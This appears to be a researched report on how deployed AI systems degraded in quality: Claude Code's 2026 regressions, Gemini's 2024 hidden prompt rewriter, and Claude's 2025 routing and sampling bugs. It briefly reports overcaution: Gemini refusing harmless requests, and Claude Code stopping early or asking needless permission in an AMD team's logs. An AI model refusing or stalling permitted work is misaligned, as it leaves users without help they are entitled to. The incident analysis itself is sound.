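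### Testing a prompt one line at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

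The line shortened the model's text, but Anthropic had not expected it to harm the code. The company's explanation of why Opus 4.7 writes so much suggests how that harm could have happened. Text that a model writes between tool calls becomes part of its later input, so a tight length limit may remove some of the working it would otherwise build on.

Anthropic found the problem by ablation, the method xAI had used on Grok's instructions. Engineers run a set of test tasks with the full prompt, remove one line and run the tasks again:

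$$\text{effect of removing line } i = S(P \text{ without } i) - S(P)$$

Here $P$ is the full prompt and $S$ is the test score. If the model scores 67 with the full prompt and 70 without a certain line, removing the line gains 3 points, so the line was probably doing harm. This time Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

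When engineers test many lines of instruction on many evaluations, a few will show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 lost 3 per cent, though Anthropic doesn't give the size of the test or say whether the figure is in percentage points.

Removing lines one at a time can also miss faults. Suppose a prompt has two lines that both demand short answers, and either alone lowers the score from 70 to 67. Removing one leaves the other in force, so the score stays at 67 and both lines look harmless until they are removed together. Anthropic says its length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes, so some kind of interaction mattered here.

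### Three faults that looked like one

A user who complained on 1 April might have been affected by medium effort, lost reasoning, both or neither, depending on their plan, their settings and whether their session had been idle. Anthropic restored high effort for at least some customers on 7 April, but sessions that had been idle kept losing reasoning until that problem was fixed on 10 April. Less than a week later, the length limit took effect. Users could easily have seen these separate problems as one long decline that Anthropic kept failing to fix.

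Anthropic had begun to look into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Claude users had made similar complaints in 2025, when infrastructure bugs were to blame. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible, and some users said they felt "gaslit".

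Many users suspected that Anthropic's real motive was to save computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage and notes that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95 per cent of the time, against a cloud standard of 99.99. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it says it never intentionally degrades its models. Cost probably played some part in the effort change, since Cherny mentioned it himself. Saving computing power does not explain the caching bug well, because the bug made Anthropic's servers do more work.

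### What users measured

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the title of her analysis as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates".

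Her team used a script to detect when the model stopped too early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission. TechRadar reports that such cases rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. Claw Times says they began on 8 March, four days after the effort change. The model also went from reading code 6.6 times before an edit to reading it twice.

The timing fits the lower effort setting quite well, but it is too early for the caching bug. Laurenzo also found that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67 per cent by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 had introduced a mode on 9 February in which the model decides how long to reason, and Claude Code had begun hiding reasoning from the screen, which also kept it out of the saved transcripts. The missing reasoning weakens her estimate of depth but not her counts of tool calls,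 which don't depend on visible reasoning.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* overstates the match in saying that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with all three of Anthropic's causes. She published about two weeks before the length limit existed and only about a week after the caching bug began. Her data also come from one team, whose work may have changed over the period.

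Other figures are less useful. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Nolan reports the figure without giving the dates or method. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52 per cent of tasks done by Opus 4.7 and 51 per cent of those done by the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures compare two models, so they can't show whether Claude Code got worse between March and April.

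A regular test could have provided better evidence, but only of a large decline. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change in the pass rate must be about 13.8 points on one day's results, or 4.8 points on a week's 350 tasks. A loss of 3 per cent that lasted four days would not stand out. Such a test would probably miss the caching bug unless it left its sessions idle for an hour.

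### Spread, detection and repair

| | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spread | New default, announced in a dialog box | New version of the program, then only in sessions idle for over an hour | New system prompt, released with Opus 4.7 |
| What revealed it | Users said the tool seemed less intelligent | Users reported forgetfulness and fast-draining limits | Ablation on a broader set of tests |
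| How Anthropic reversed it | Raised the default, after 34 days by its own account | Corrected the code after 15 days | Removed the line after 4 days |

Anthropic does not say how quickly each change reached its full share of users. All three were easy to reverse once the company knew what to change, and none required new weights. But reversing them could not correct code the assistant had already written. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, where nobody reads each answer, a decline in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

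InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the 25-word limit, so Anthropic may have removed the harmful line and left milder ones in place.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April and promised several new controls:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
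- Its automated code reviewer will be able to see related repositories.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers will continue to run ablations.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Engineers have written guidance to limit a change meant for one model to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less intelligent will have a trial period, broader tests and a gradual rollout.
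- A new account on X, @ClaudeDevs, will explain product decisions.

The broader tests and the limit to one model directly address the length line, which was written for Opus 4.7 but also affected two older models. A gradual rollout would help with all three kinds of fault, because engineers could compare users with and without a change. Greater use of the public version might not have exposed the caching bug, since the display change hid it there too.

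Medium effort has since returned as a default. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, API requests to that model run at medium unless the developer chooses another level, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to high. Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level, so the two settings are not directly comparable. Developers can now ask the API to report when it drops reasoning that a model can't read. Such a report might not have revealed the March bug, because Claude Code itself was requesting the deletions.

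## Prompt rewriters: Gemini's images of people in February 2024

A prompt rewriter replaces the user's own words, often without the user being told, whereas the harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt left them unchanged. A rewriter is the most likely reason Google's chatbot Gemini drew historically implausible people in February 2024.

Google had added image generation to Gemini, formerly called Bard, at the start of February 2024. The Washington Post reported that when one user requested "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", Gemini produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) also describes images of multiracial Nazis and of medieval British kings with unlikely origins.

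Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation* describes the less striking post that first drew wide attention, in which requests for Australian, American, British and German women all produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, pointed out that this was not incorrect. Any one of the images could be a fair answer, and only the four together suggested that something was pushing the results in one direction.

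On Wednesday 21 February Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark". The next day it paused Gemini's generation of images of people and promised an improved version "soon", in a statement that Fortune (2024) reproduces.

### What a rewriter does to a request

Image models work best from detailed descriptions, but most people type short ones. So when OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, it had GPT-4 write the prompts. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 adds details to vague requests and removes the names of public figures. For example, it changes "Lebron James as a jockey" to "A professional basketball player as a jockey".

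Microsoft offered the same model to its cloud customers, and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* follows one request through the system:

1. A customer's program asks for one image of "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline".
2. A language model receives these six words with a standing instruction about safety and quality. It writes a new description of 86 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.
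3. Filters check for forbidden content.
4. DALL·E 3 draws the picture from the new description.
5. The program receives the image, along with the new description in a field called revised_prompt.

A customer who had a grey morning in mind would get a sunset, and the next customer to send the same six words might get something else. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows two rewrites of one request for a raccoon in formal clothes, one with a tuxedo and one with a black jacket. Although the rewrites vary, a bad instruction can shift all of them in the same direction.

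### Deciding which people to change

In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in its images were mostly white, young and female. It had addressed a similar problem in July 2022, when it began adding words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts for an earlier model. For DALL·E 3, it changed GPT-4's system prompt so that its rewritten prompts would describe more varied people if the user had not specified any.

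OpenAI illustrates the effect with images of "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after the change. It also scored several versions of the rewriter on how closely they followed its own idea of good behaviour. The scores are only meaningful relative to each other:

| Second rewrite | Original system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
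| By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The new system prompt alone gained 3.2 points. A second rewrite would have gained another 11 to 13, but OpenAI launched without one, partly because it would have made users wait longer. The test seems to grade the rewritten text rather than the finished images, so it is only indirect evidence of who appeared in them.

The rewriter sometimes added people where they did not belong, which OpenAI called over-grounding. It turned one request about "tiny potato kings" into a scene with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman standing among the potato citizens.

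A rewriter has to select which requests to change. Neither "A portrait of a veterinarian" nor "A German soldier in 1943" mentions ethnicity, but the place and date in the second largely settle it. A rule that checks only for explicit words about race would treat the two requests alike.

With DALL·E 3, small differences in wording could affect whether the rewritten prompt mentioned diversity. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, report that "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", while the rewrite of "rich people" did not mention diversity. They also requested "a successful person" 20 times. None of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every image showed what looked like a young white man. Because they could read the rewritten prompts, they could trace this bias to the image model. Gemini's users had no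 field showing the rewritten prompt, so they could not make the same check.

### Was it a rewriter?

Google gave its fullest explanation the day after the pause, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google's "tuning" to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range. He wrote that, separately, the model had become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He did not describe the tuning. The word could mean further training of the weights, but OpenAI uses it in the system card for changes to a system prompt.

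Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave the Washington Post two possible causes. Google might have been adding terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have been generating more images than it needed, perhaps ten, and favouring those of people with darker skin when it chose four to display.

The second method, re-ranking, can only choose from images that the model has already drawn. Suppose that Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature, made one Founding Father in ten non-white. A batch of ten would contain at least four non-white men only about 1.3 per cent of the time. People tend to post the most striking results, so one such batch doesn't rule out re-ranking. But re-ranking is a poor explanation for similar results across many kinds of request, unless Imagen 2 already drew non-white people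 often.

Some users reported that they could make the added words visible by ending a request with an unfinished phrase, such as "medieval English king with a sign that says". The sign in the picture then read something like "black african". A rewriter that adds terms to the end of a prompt would produce this result, but re-ranking or an image model trained to draw more varied people would not.

In a screenshot on Know Your Meme, a user asks Gemini for an image of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini declines, but offers a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had mentioned none. This would make sense if the program had inserted those terms into the prompt as though the user had typed them. Ars Technica also cites someone who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to explain the system. That is weaker evidence, because chatbots can make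 up accounts of how they work.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* presents Gemini's prompt rewriting as fact. It also advertises an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". This is close to confirmation from Google, though the words are Platformer's.

*Google's Culture of Fear*, an article by Solana that is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, gives the most detailed account. Unnamed people close to the project told him that Gemini passed image requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them. A request for an auto mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman and a Native American man. Google had reportedly trained this rewriter on examples that a third model generated by following several pages of instructions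 about diversity.

If Solana's sources are right, the fault was partly in the rewriter's weights. Editing the instructions would then have changed nothing until Google produced new examples and retrained the rewriter, which would have taken longer than deleting a line from a system prompt.

Experiments on DALL·E 3 show that added instructions can produce this kind of error. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test of 756 fact-checked cases, including real historical figures. Instructions to show diversity increased the number of racial and gender groups in the images but reduced historical accuracy. Supplying historical facts along with the instructions improved accuracy considerably and kept the images diverse.

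The case for a rewriter is strong, because the words on the signs are hard to explain in any other way and OpenAI was already using the technique. But the screenshots are unverified, and Google did not publish the mechanism. Google may also have combined a rewriter with re-ranking or further training.

### What rewriting can cost

A rewriter can also make results worse in ways that users don't notice. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this in an online experiment, described in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked for prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus.

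The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts as usual, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. They did not tell participants that a program might alter their words. For each prompt they generated ten images and used CLIP, a neural network that represents pictures as lists of numbers, to measure how similar the images were to the target.

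Among the 1,893 participants in the analysis, those who used DALL·E 3 without the normal rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than those who used DALL·E 2. With rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069. The share of the advantage lost was therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.0069}{0.0164} \approx 0.58$$

or 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 40 to 76 per cent. When the researchers ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts on DALL·E 3 without the normal rewriting, the gain was 0.0084. So people who had never used the newer model wrote prompts that worked slightly better on it than the rewritten prompts of people who had.

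Jahani and colleagues read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning, so a participant who changed one word to see its effect could not know what else GPT-4 had changed.

The 58 per cent loss was small in absolute terms, because the full advantage of DALL·E 3 was only about 0.19 standard deviations. Copying a particular picture is also especially hard for a rewriter, since any detail it invents is likely to be wrong. Someone who just wants an attractive picture of a banana may be better off with the extra detail. However, GPT-4 still altered some prompts in the group that was meant to have no rewriting, so the true loss on this task may be higher than 58 per cent.

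### Six months without people

Google has not described an update that introduced the fault, so Gemini was probably drawing such images from launch, about three weeks before the pause. Raghavan wrote that the unnecessary refusals, by contrast, arose as the model became more cautious over time.

It is unclear how many requests were affected. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six requests that did not mention race, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and got white people each time. If a rewriter was in use, it either left these requests unchanged or added terms that did not change the result.

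Users on X revealed the fault, and Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread their posts. Solana's sources claim that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. Even without a warning, a few test requests for historical figures would probably have exposed the fault.

Google could stop the images quickly by turning off the feature. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports that Gemini would not generate any images when the magazine's staff tried on the Thursday morning. A rollback was not a good option because the feature was new. Removing only the rewriter, if there was one, might have brought back the narrow range of people Google had been trying to avoid.

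Hassabis hoped to have the feature back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*, but it took just over six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement of its return to 28 August. Over the following days, Google began rolling it out to paying subscribers, in English first, and gave no date for free users.

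The new version used a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* also credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and clear product principles. Google did not mention a rewriter. Because so much changed at once, outsiders can't tell which changes fixed the historical images.

### Rewriters in 2026

The rewriter that Microsoft documented went out of use when Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026. Customers could read the rewriter's output but could never turn it off.

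OpenAI still rewrites prompts. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, when a developer uses the image tool through a general model such as GPT-5.5, that model automatically revises the prompt and returns the revision in the revised_prompt field. The app's users see the revision only if the app displays it. Developers can also send prompts directly to OpenAI's image models, and *Images* lists revised_prompt as an optional field there.

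Google's cloud service gives developers more control. In March 2026 its rewriter was on by default for three versions of Imagen 4 and one of Imagen 3, and developers could turn it off with the enhancePrompt setting. But Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so developers can't see how the rewriter has changed a longer prompt. These rules apply to the cloud service, not the Gemini app.

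Image models still show the bias that rewriters were meant to correct. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) analyses 3,200 images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 produced from four neutral prompts. Both models favoured certain kinds of people, though their biases were opposite in some respects.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes a rewriter with an explicit demographic target. A language model looks up the make-up of a group and returns the figures with sources and a confidence score. In one example, the figures for doctors are 55.2 per cent white, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent other, with a confidence score of 0.82. The system then writes variants of the prompt in roughly those proportions. This makes the rewriter's assumptions easier to check than those behind a general instruction to be diverse. But 30 of the 36 test prompts were about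 occupations, so the tests are weak evidence of how it would handle a Founding Father or a medieval king.

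## Routing and sampling code: Claude in August and September 2025

An answer can go wrong even when the weights are sound and the model has received the right text. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that served Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes them in unusual detail. A router sent requests to the wrong servers, a bad configuration put stray foreign characters into answers, and the sampling code sometimes dropped the most likely next token.

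Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the faults overlapped, so one user could get bad answers repeatedly while another using the same model noticed nothing.

### Short requests on long-text servers

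That summer Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4 take in up to one million tokens of text at once, a limit called the context window. Some servers were already set up for such long inputs, and from 5 August the router also sent them some short requests, which got worse answers there. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers did worse on short requests.

At first the fault sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for long text. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the change sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, 20 times the initial share.

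The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that handled one request was likely to get the follow-ups too. Operators often route this way so that the server can reuse its stored results. Here, a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there.

About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Sticky routing probably kept that share lower than independent routing would have, but concentrated the errors on the users it did affect. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 44 independently routed requests would have had a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted ($1 - 0.992^{44}$). Claude Code can send that many in an hour or two of work, since each tool call usually leads to another request, and the sessions that Stella Laurenzo analysed in 2026 averaged 34 tool calls.

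OpenAI also had a routing failure that month, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model and a slower reasoning model behind one router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". A routing mistake could therefore give the user different weights, whereas Claude's misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4. On 8 August, Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" because the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He did not say what broke, but hard questions were presumably going to the fast model. OpenAI adjusted the rule for switching, and within a week it let users choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking", as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access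 To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that it removed automatic switching for free and Go users in December 2025 and made it optional for paying users in March 2026.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers behind its own API that use Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up these servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. A user who asked a question in English might see the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer, and one who asked for code might get an obvious syntax error.

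Top-p selection offers little protection against this kind of fault, because once an error has raised a Thai token's probability to 30 per cent, the sampling code keeps that token as a candidate.

The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Anthropic's first public notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, covered only the two Opus models. In it, Anthropic dated the trouble with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August and blamed a rollout of the serving stack. This was almost certainly the same fault, because the dates and models match closely. If so, Anthropic undid the change for Opus 4.1 about five days before it realised that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

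Stray foreign text can also have a different cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about its coding agent that autumn. Some answers had switched language mid-sentence, including an explanation of code that began in English and ended in Korean. The team traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which allows the model to produce only tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced a sequence of tokens unlike those in the model's training, and the model then switched language. The team believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

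### How the most likely token disappeared

The fault in Claude's sampling code went back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where it should always pick that token. They added a workaround for that case and left the rest of the code unchanged.

The cause was a difference in precision. Claude's models compute the probabilities for the next token in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor natively uses 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, runs some operations in 32 bits by default to save time. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same most likely token sometimes compared different numbers.

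For example, suppose token A has a logit of 20.01 and token B has one of 20.06. BF16 keeps only seven binary digits after the leading 1, as PyTorch's *precision tutorial* demonstrates by losing the eighth. That leaves 128 evenly spaced values from 16 up to 32, in steps of 0.125. The values on either side of both logits are 20.0 and 20.125. The halfway point is 20.0625, so both logits round down:

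| Format | A | B | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 20.01 | 20.06 | B |
| BF16 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Tie |

An operation that works in BF16 has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which might be A. Suppose it puts only A on a shortlist. A later operation that works in 32 bits would rank B as the most likely token, but B is not on the shortlist. Anthropic's code is more complicated, but the disagreement is of the same kind. Losing B would matter little in this example, because A was almost as likely.

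On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. The workaround had been hiding a more serious bug in the compiler. After its removal, approximate top-k, a fast operation for finding the most probable tokens, returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

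Anthropic used an approximation because exact sorting was slow. Its models are spread across tens of chips or more, so sorting the tokens requires the chips to exchange data. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method Anthropic used, as a way to find the closest matches in large databases. The method divides a list into bins, keeps only the best entry in each and, if necessary, sorts the entries it kept.

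Suppose six tokens have scores of 9, 8, 5, 3, 7 and 1, and the method puts them in three bins of two: (9, 8), (5, 3) and (7, 1). It keeps 9, 5 and 7. The true top three are 9, 8 and 7, so it has missed the 8, which had the bad luck to share a bin with the 9. Chern and colleagues estimate how often such losses happen by treating the K best entries as balls thrown at random into L bins. The expected share of them that have a bin to themselves is

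$$\left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{K-1}$$

With the 50 best tokens and 1,000 bins, this is $0.999^{49}$, or about 95 per cent. The method therefore misses a few tokens, mostly lower down the list. It cannot miss the best one, because the best token overall is also the best in its own bin. So when Claude's code lost that token, the operation was malfunctioning, not just approximating.

Dropping the most likely token can change an answer a lot. In the earlier three-token example, A has a probability of 0.665, B 0.245 and C 0.090. If the code drops A, the other two add up to 0.335. Dividing by that total raises B to 0.731 and C to 0.269, so B becomes the usual choice instead of an occasional one.

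Losing the most likely token is worse when the model is nearly certain. If A had a probability of 0.98, B 0.015 and C 0.005, losing A would leave B with 0.75 and C with 0.25. The code would then choose between two tokens that originally had a combined probability of 2 per cent. In a computer program, A might be the only bracket that makes the line valid.

Engineers struggled to isolate the bug because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A short test program gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs) but wrong ones on TPUs. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

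### Rare errors in long answers

A fault that spoils very few tokens can still spoil many answers. If each token has an independent probability $q$ of being bad, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens contains at least one bad token is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Anthropic doesn't say how often its faults produced a bad token, but suppose the rate was 1 in 1,000:

| Length of answer | Answers with at least one bad token |
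|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 5% |
| 500 tokens | 39% |
| 5,000 tokens | 99% |

People who had Claude write long programs would see errors constantly, even on a server where people who asked for a quick fact would rarely see any.

The real errors were probably not independent. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so bad tokens would tend to cluster in the same answers, affecting fewer answers but damaging each one more. A single bad token can also cause later errors, since a model that writes a wrong variable name on line 3 of a program may repeat it on every later line.

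### Evidence from the platforms

Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and Anthropic aims to give the same quality on all of them.

Neither the stray characters nor the top-k bug affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. This is good evidence that the weights were not at fault, assuming a model has the same weights on every platform. If Sonnet 4 had learned in training to put Thai into English answers, it would have done so on Bedrock too.

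Misrouting occurred on all three platforms, but at very different rates. It peaked at 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform, 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. Differences this large are hard to explain by the questions people asked, but would make sense if each platform had its own mix of servers and routing rules.

Comparing models also points to the shared software. Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 have different weights, but all three began to produce stray characters on 25 August. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. One change to the shared software is a much more likely cause than three sets of weights going wrong on the same day.

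Comparing platforms is less useful for telling whether the fault was in the chip or the code running on it. Google makes TPUs, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Vertex AI uses them to serve Claude. If it does, the chips worked properly there, and the fault must have come from what Anthropic had deployed on its own TPU servers. If it doesn't, the comparison doesn't show whether the chips, the compiler or Anthropic's code was to blame, and only the tests on the top-k operation point to the compiler.

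### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, then deploys it to a small "canary" group before releasing it to everyone. These steps did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It can write a bad token, correct itself and still reach the right answer, which a benchmark that marks only the final answer would count as a success.

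If 39 per cent of answers contained a bad token and Claude recovered in 95 per cent of those cases, users would see something odd in about two answers out of five, but a benchmark score would fall by only about 2 percentage points. On a test with 500 questions and a typical score of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a fall of that size would look like chance variation.

A benchmark could miss misrouting entirely if engineers send the test questions straight to a healthy server, because the problem affects only users who are sent to a different one. To catch this, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

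Anthropic also admits that it failed to connect the evidence it had. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately suspected the change because it was so routine.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Someone who complained on a forum might describe a strange answer without giving the company permission to look at it. Engineers then had no prompt to test and no way to see what the bad answers had in common. Even with the prompt, they might not have been able to reproduce the top-k bug, because the result also depended on what else the server was doing. Anthropic asked users to report bad answers with the thumbs-down button or Claude Code's /bug command, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening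 privacy.

OpenAI's Codex team dealt with a similar problem by improving its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also tested each type of hardware separately and found slight problems with some older machines, which it then stopped using. Tibo attributes the complaints to several small faults and changes in how people used the product, and reports no single large fault.

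Some outside engineers thought Anthropic needed better tests of the code itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on one piece of code. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, and that Anthropic's main response was to run more evaluations of the model. He has a point, since a program can easily check whether the highest score in a list is still there after a top-k operation. But a unit test runs the operation in isolation, and this bug depended on the operations around it, so a reliable check would have had to run inside the full serving code.

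### When each platform recovered

Anthropic fixed the faults at different times for different models and platforms:

| Fault | Anthropic's own platform | Vertex AI | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Fix released on 4 September, rollout complete by 16 September | Complete by 16 September | Complete by 18 September |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 by 28 August, Sonnet 4 on 2 September | Not affected | Not affected |
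| Top-k bug | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September, Sonnet 4 later as a precaution | Not affected | Not affected |

The Bedrock date is one day after the report's date, so Anthropic either gave a planned date or updated the page afterwards.

Anthropic's public status page lagged behind these events. In an entry posted just after midnight UTC on 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025) described the misrouting and a separate bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved, but the routing fix took up to another week to reach all of Anthropic's own servers. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models. It published its full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first misrouted requests.

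Anthropic fixed the stray characters quickly by rolling back, because the earlier configuration did not have the fault. Rolling back was more awkward for the top-k bug, because the old sampling code avoided it only through the workaround and still had the precision mismatch that the new code was meant to fix. Anthropic rolled back anyway, then worked with the compiler's developers on the underlying bug.

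Anthropic also replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, which its engineers discovered during the investigation was no longer nearly as slow as it had been. They moved some further operations to 32 bits as well, and the changes made serving slightly less efficient. The stray characters and the top-k bug both involved code intended to make serving faster, and a change to load balancing made the misrouting much worse. These bugs don't, however, contradict Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

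The exact method can include slightly different tokens near the top-p cutoff. Anthropic warned developers that they might in rare cases get better results by adjusting their top-p setting.

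## Hardware kernels: ChatGPT's night of nonsense in February 2024

Two of Claude's faults in 2025 put stray characters or badly chosen tokens into answers that were otherwise mostly sound. A fault in OpenAI's kernels the year before turned whole ChatGPT answers into nonsense.

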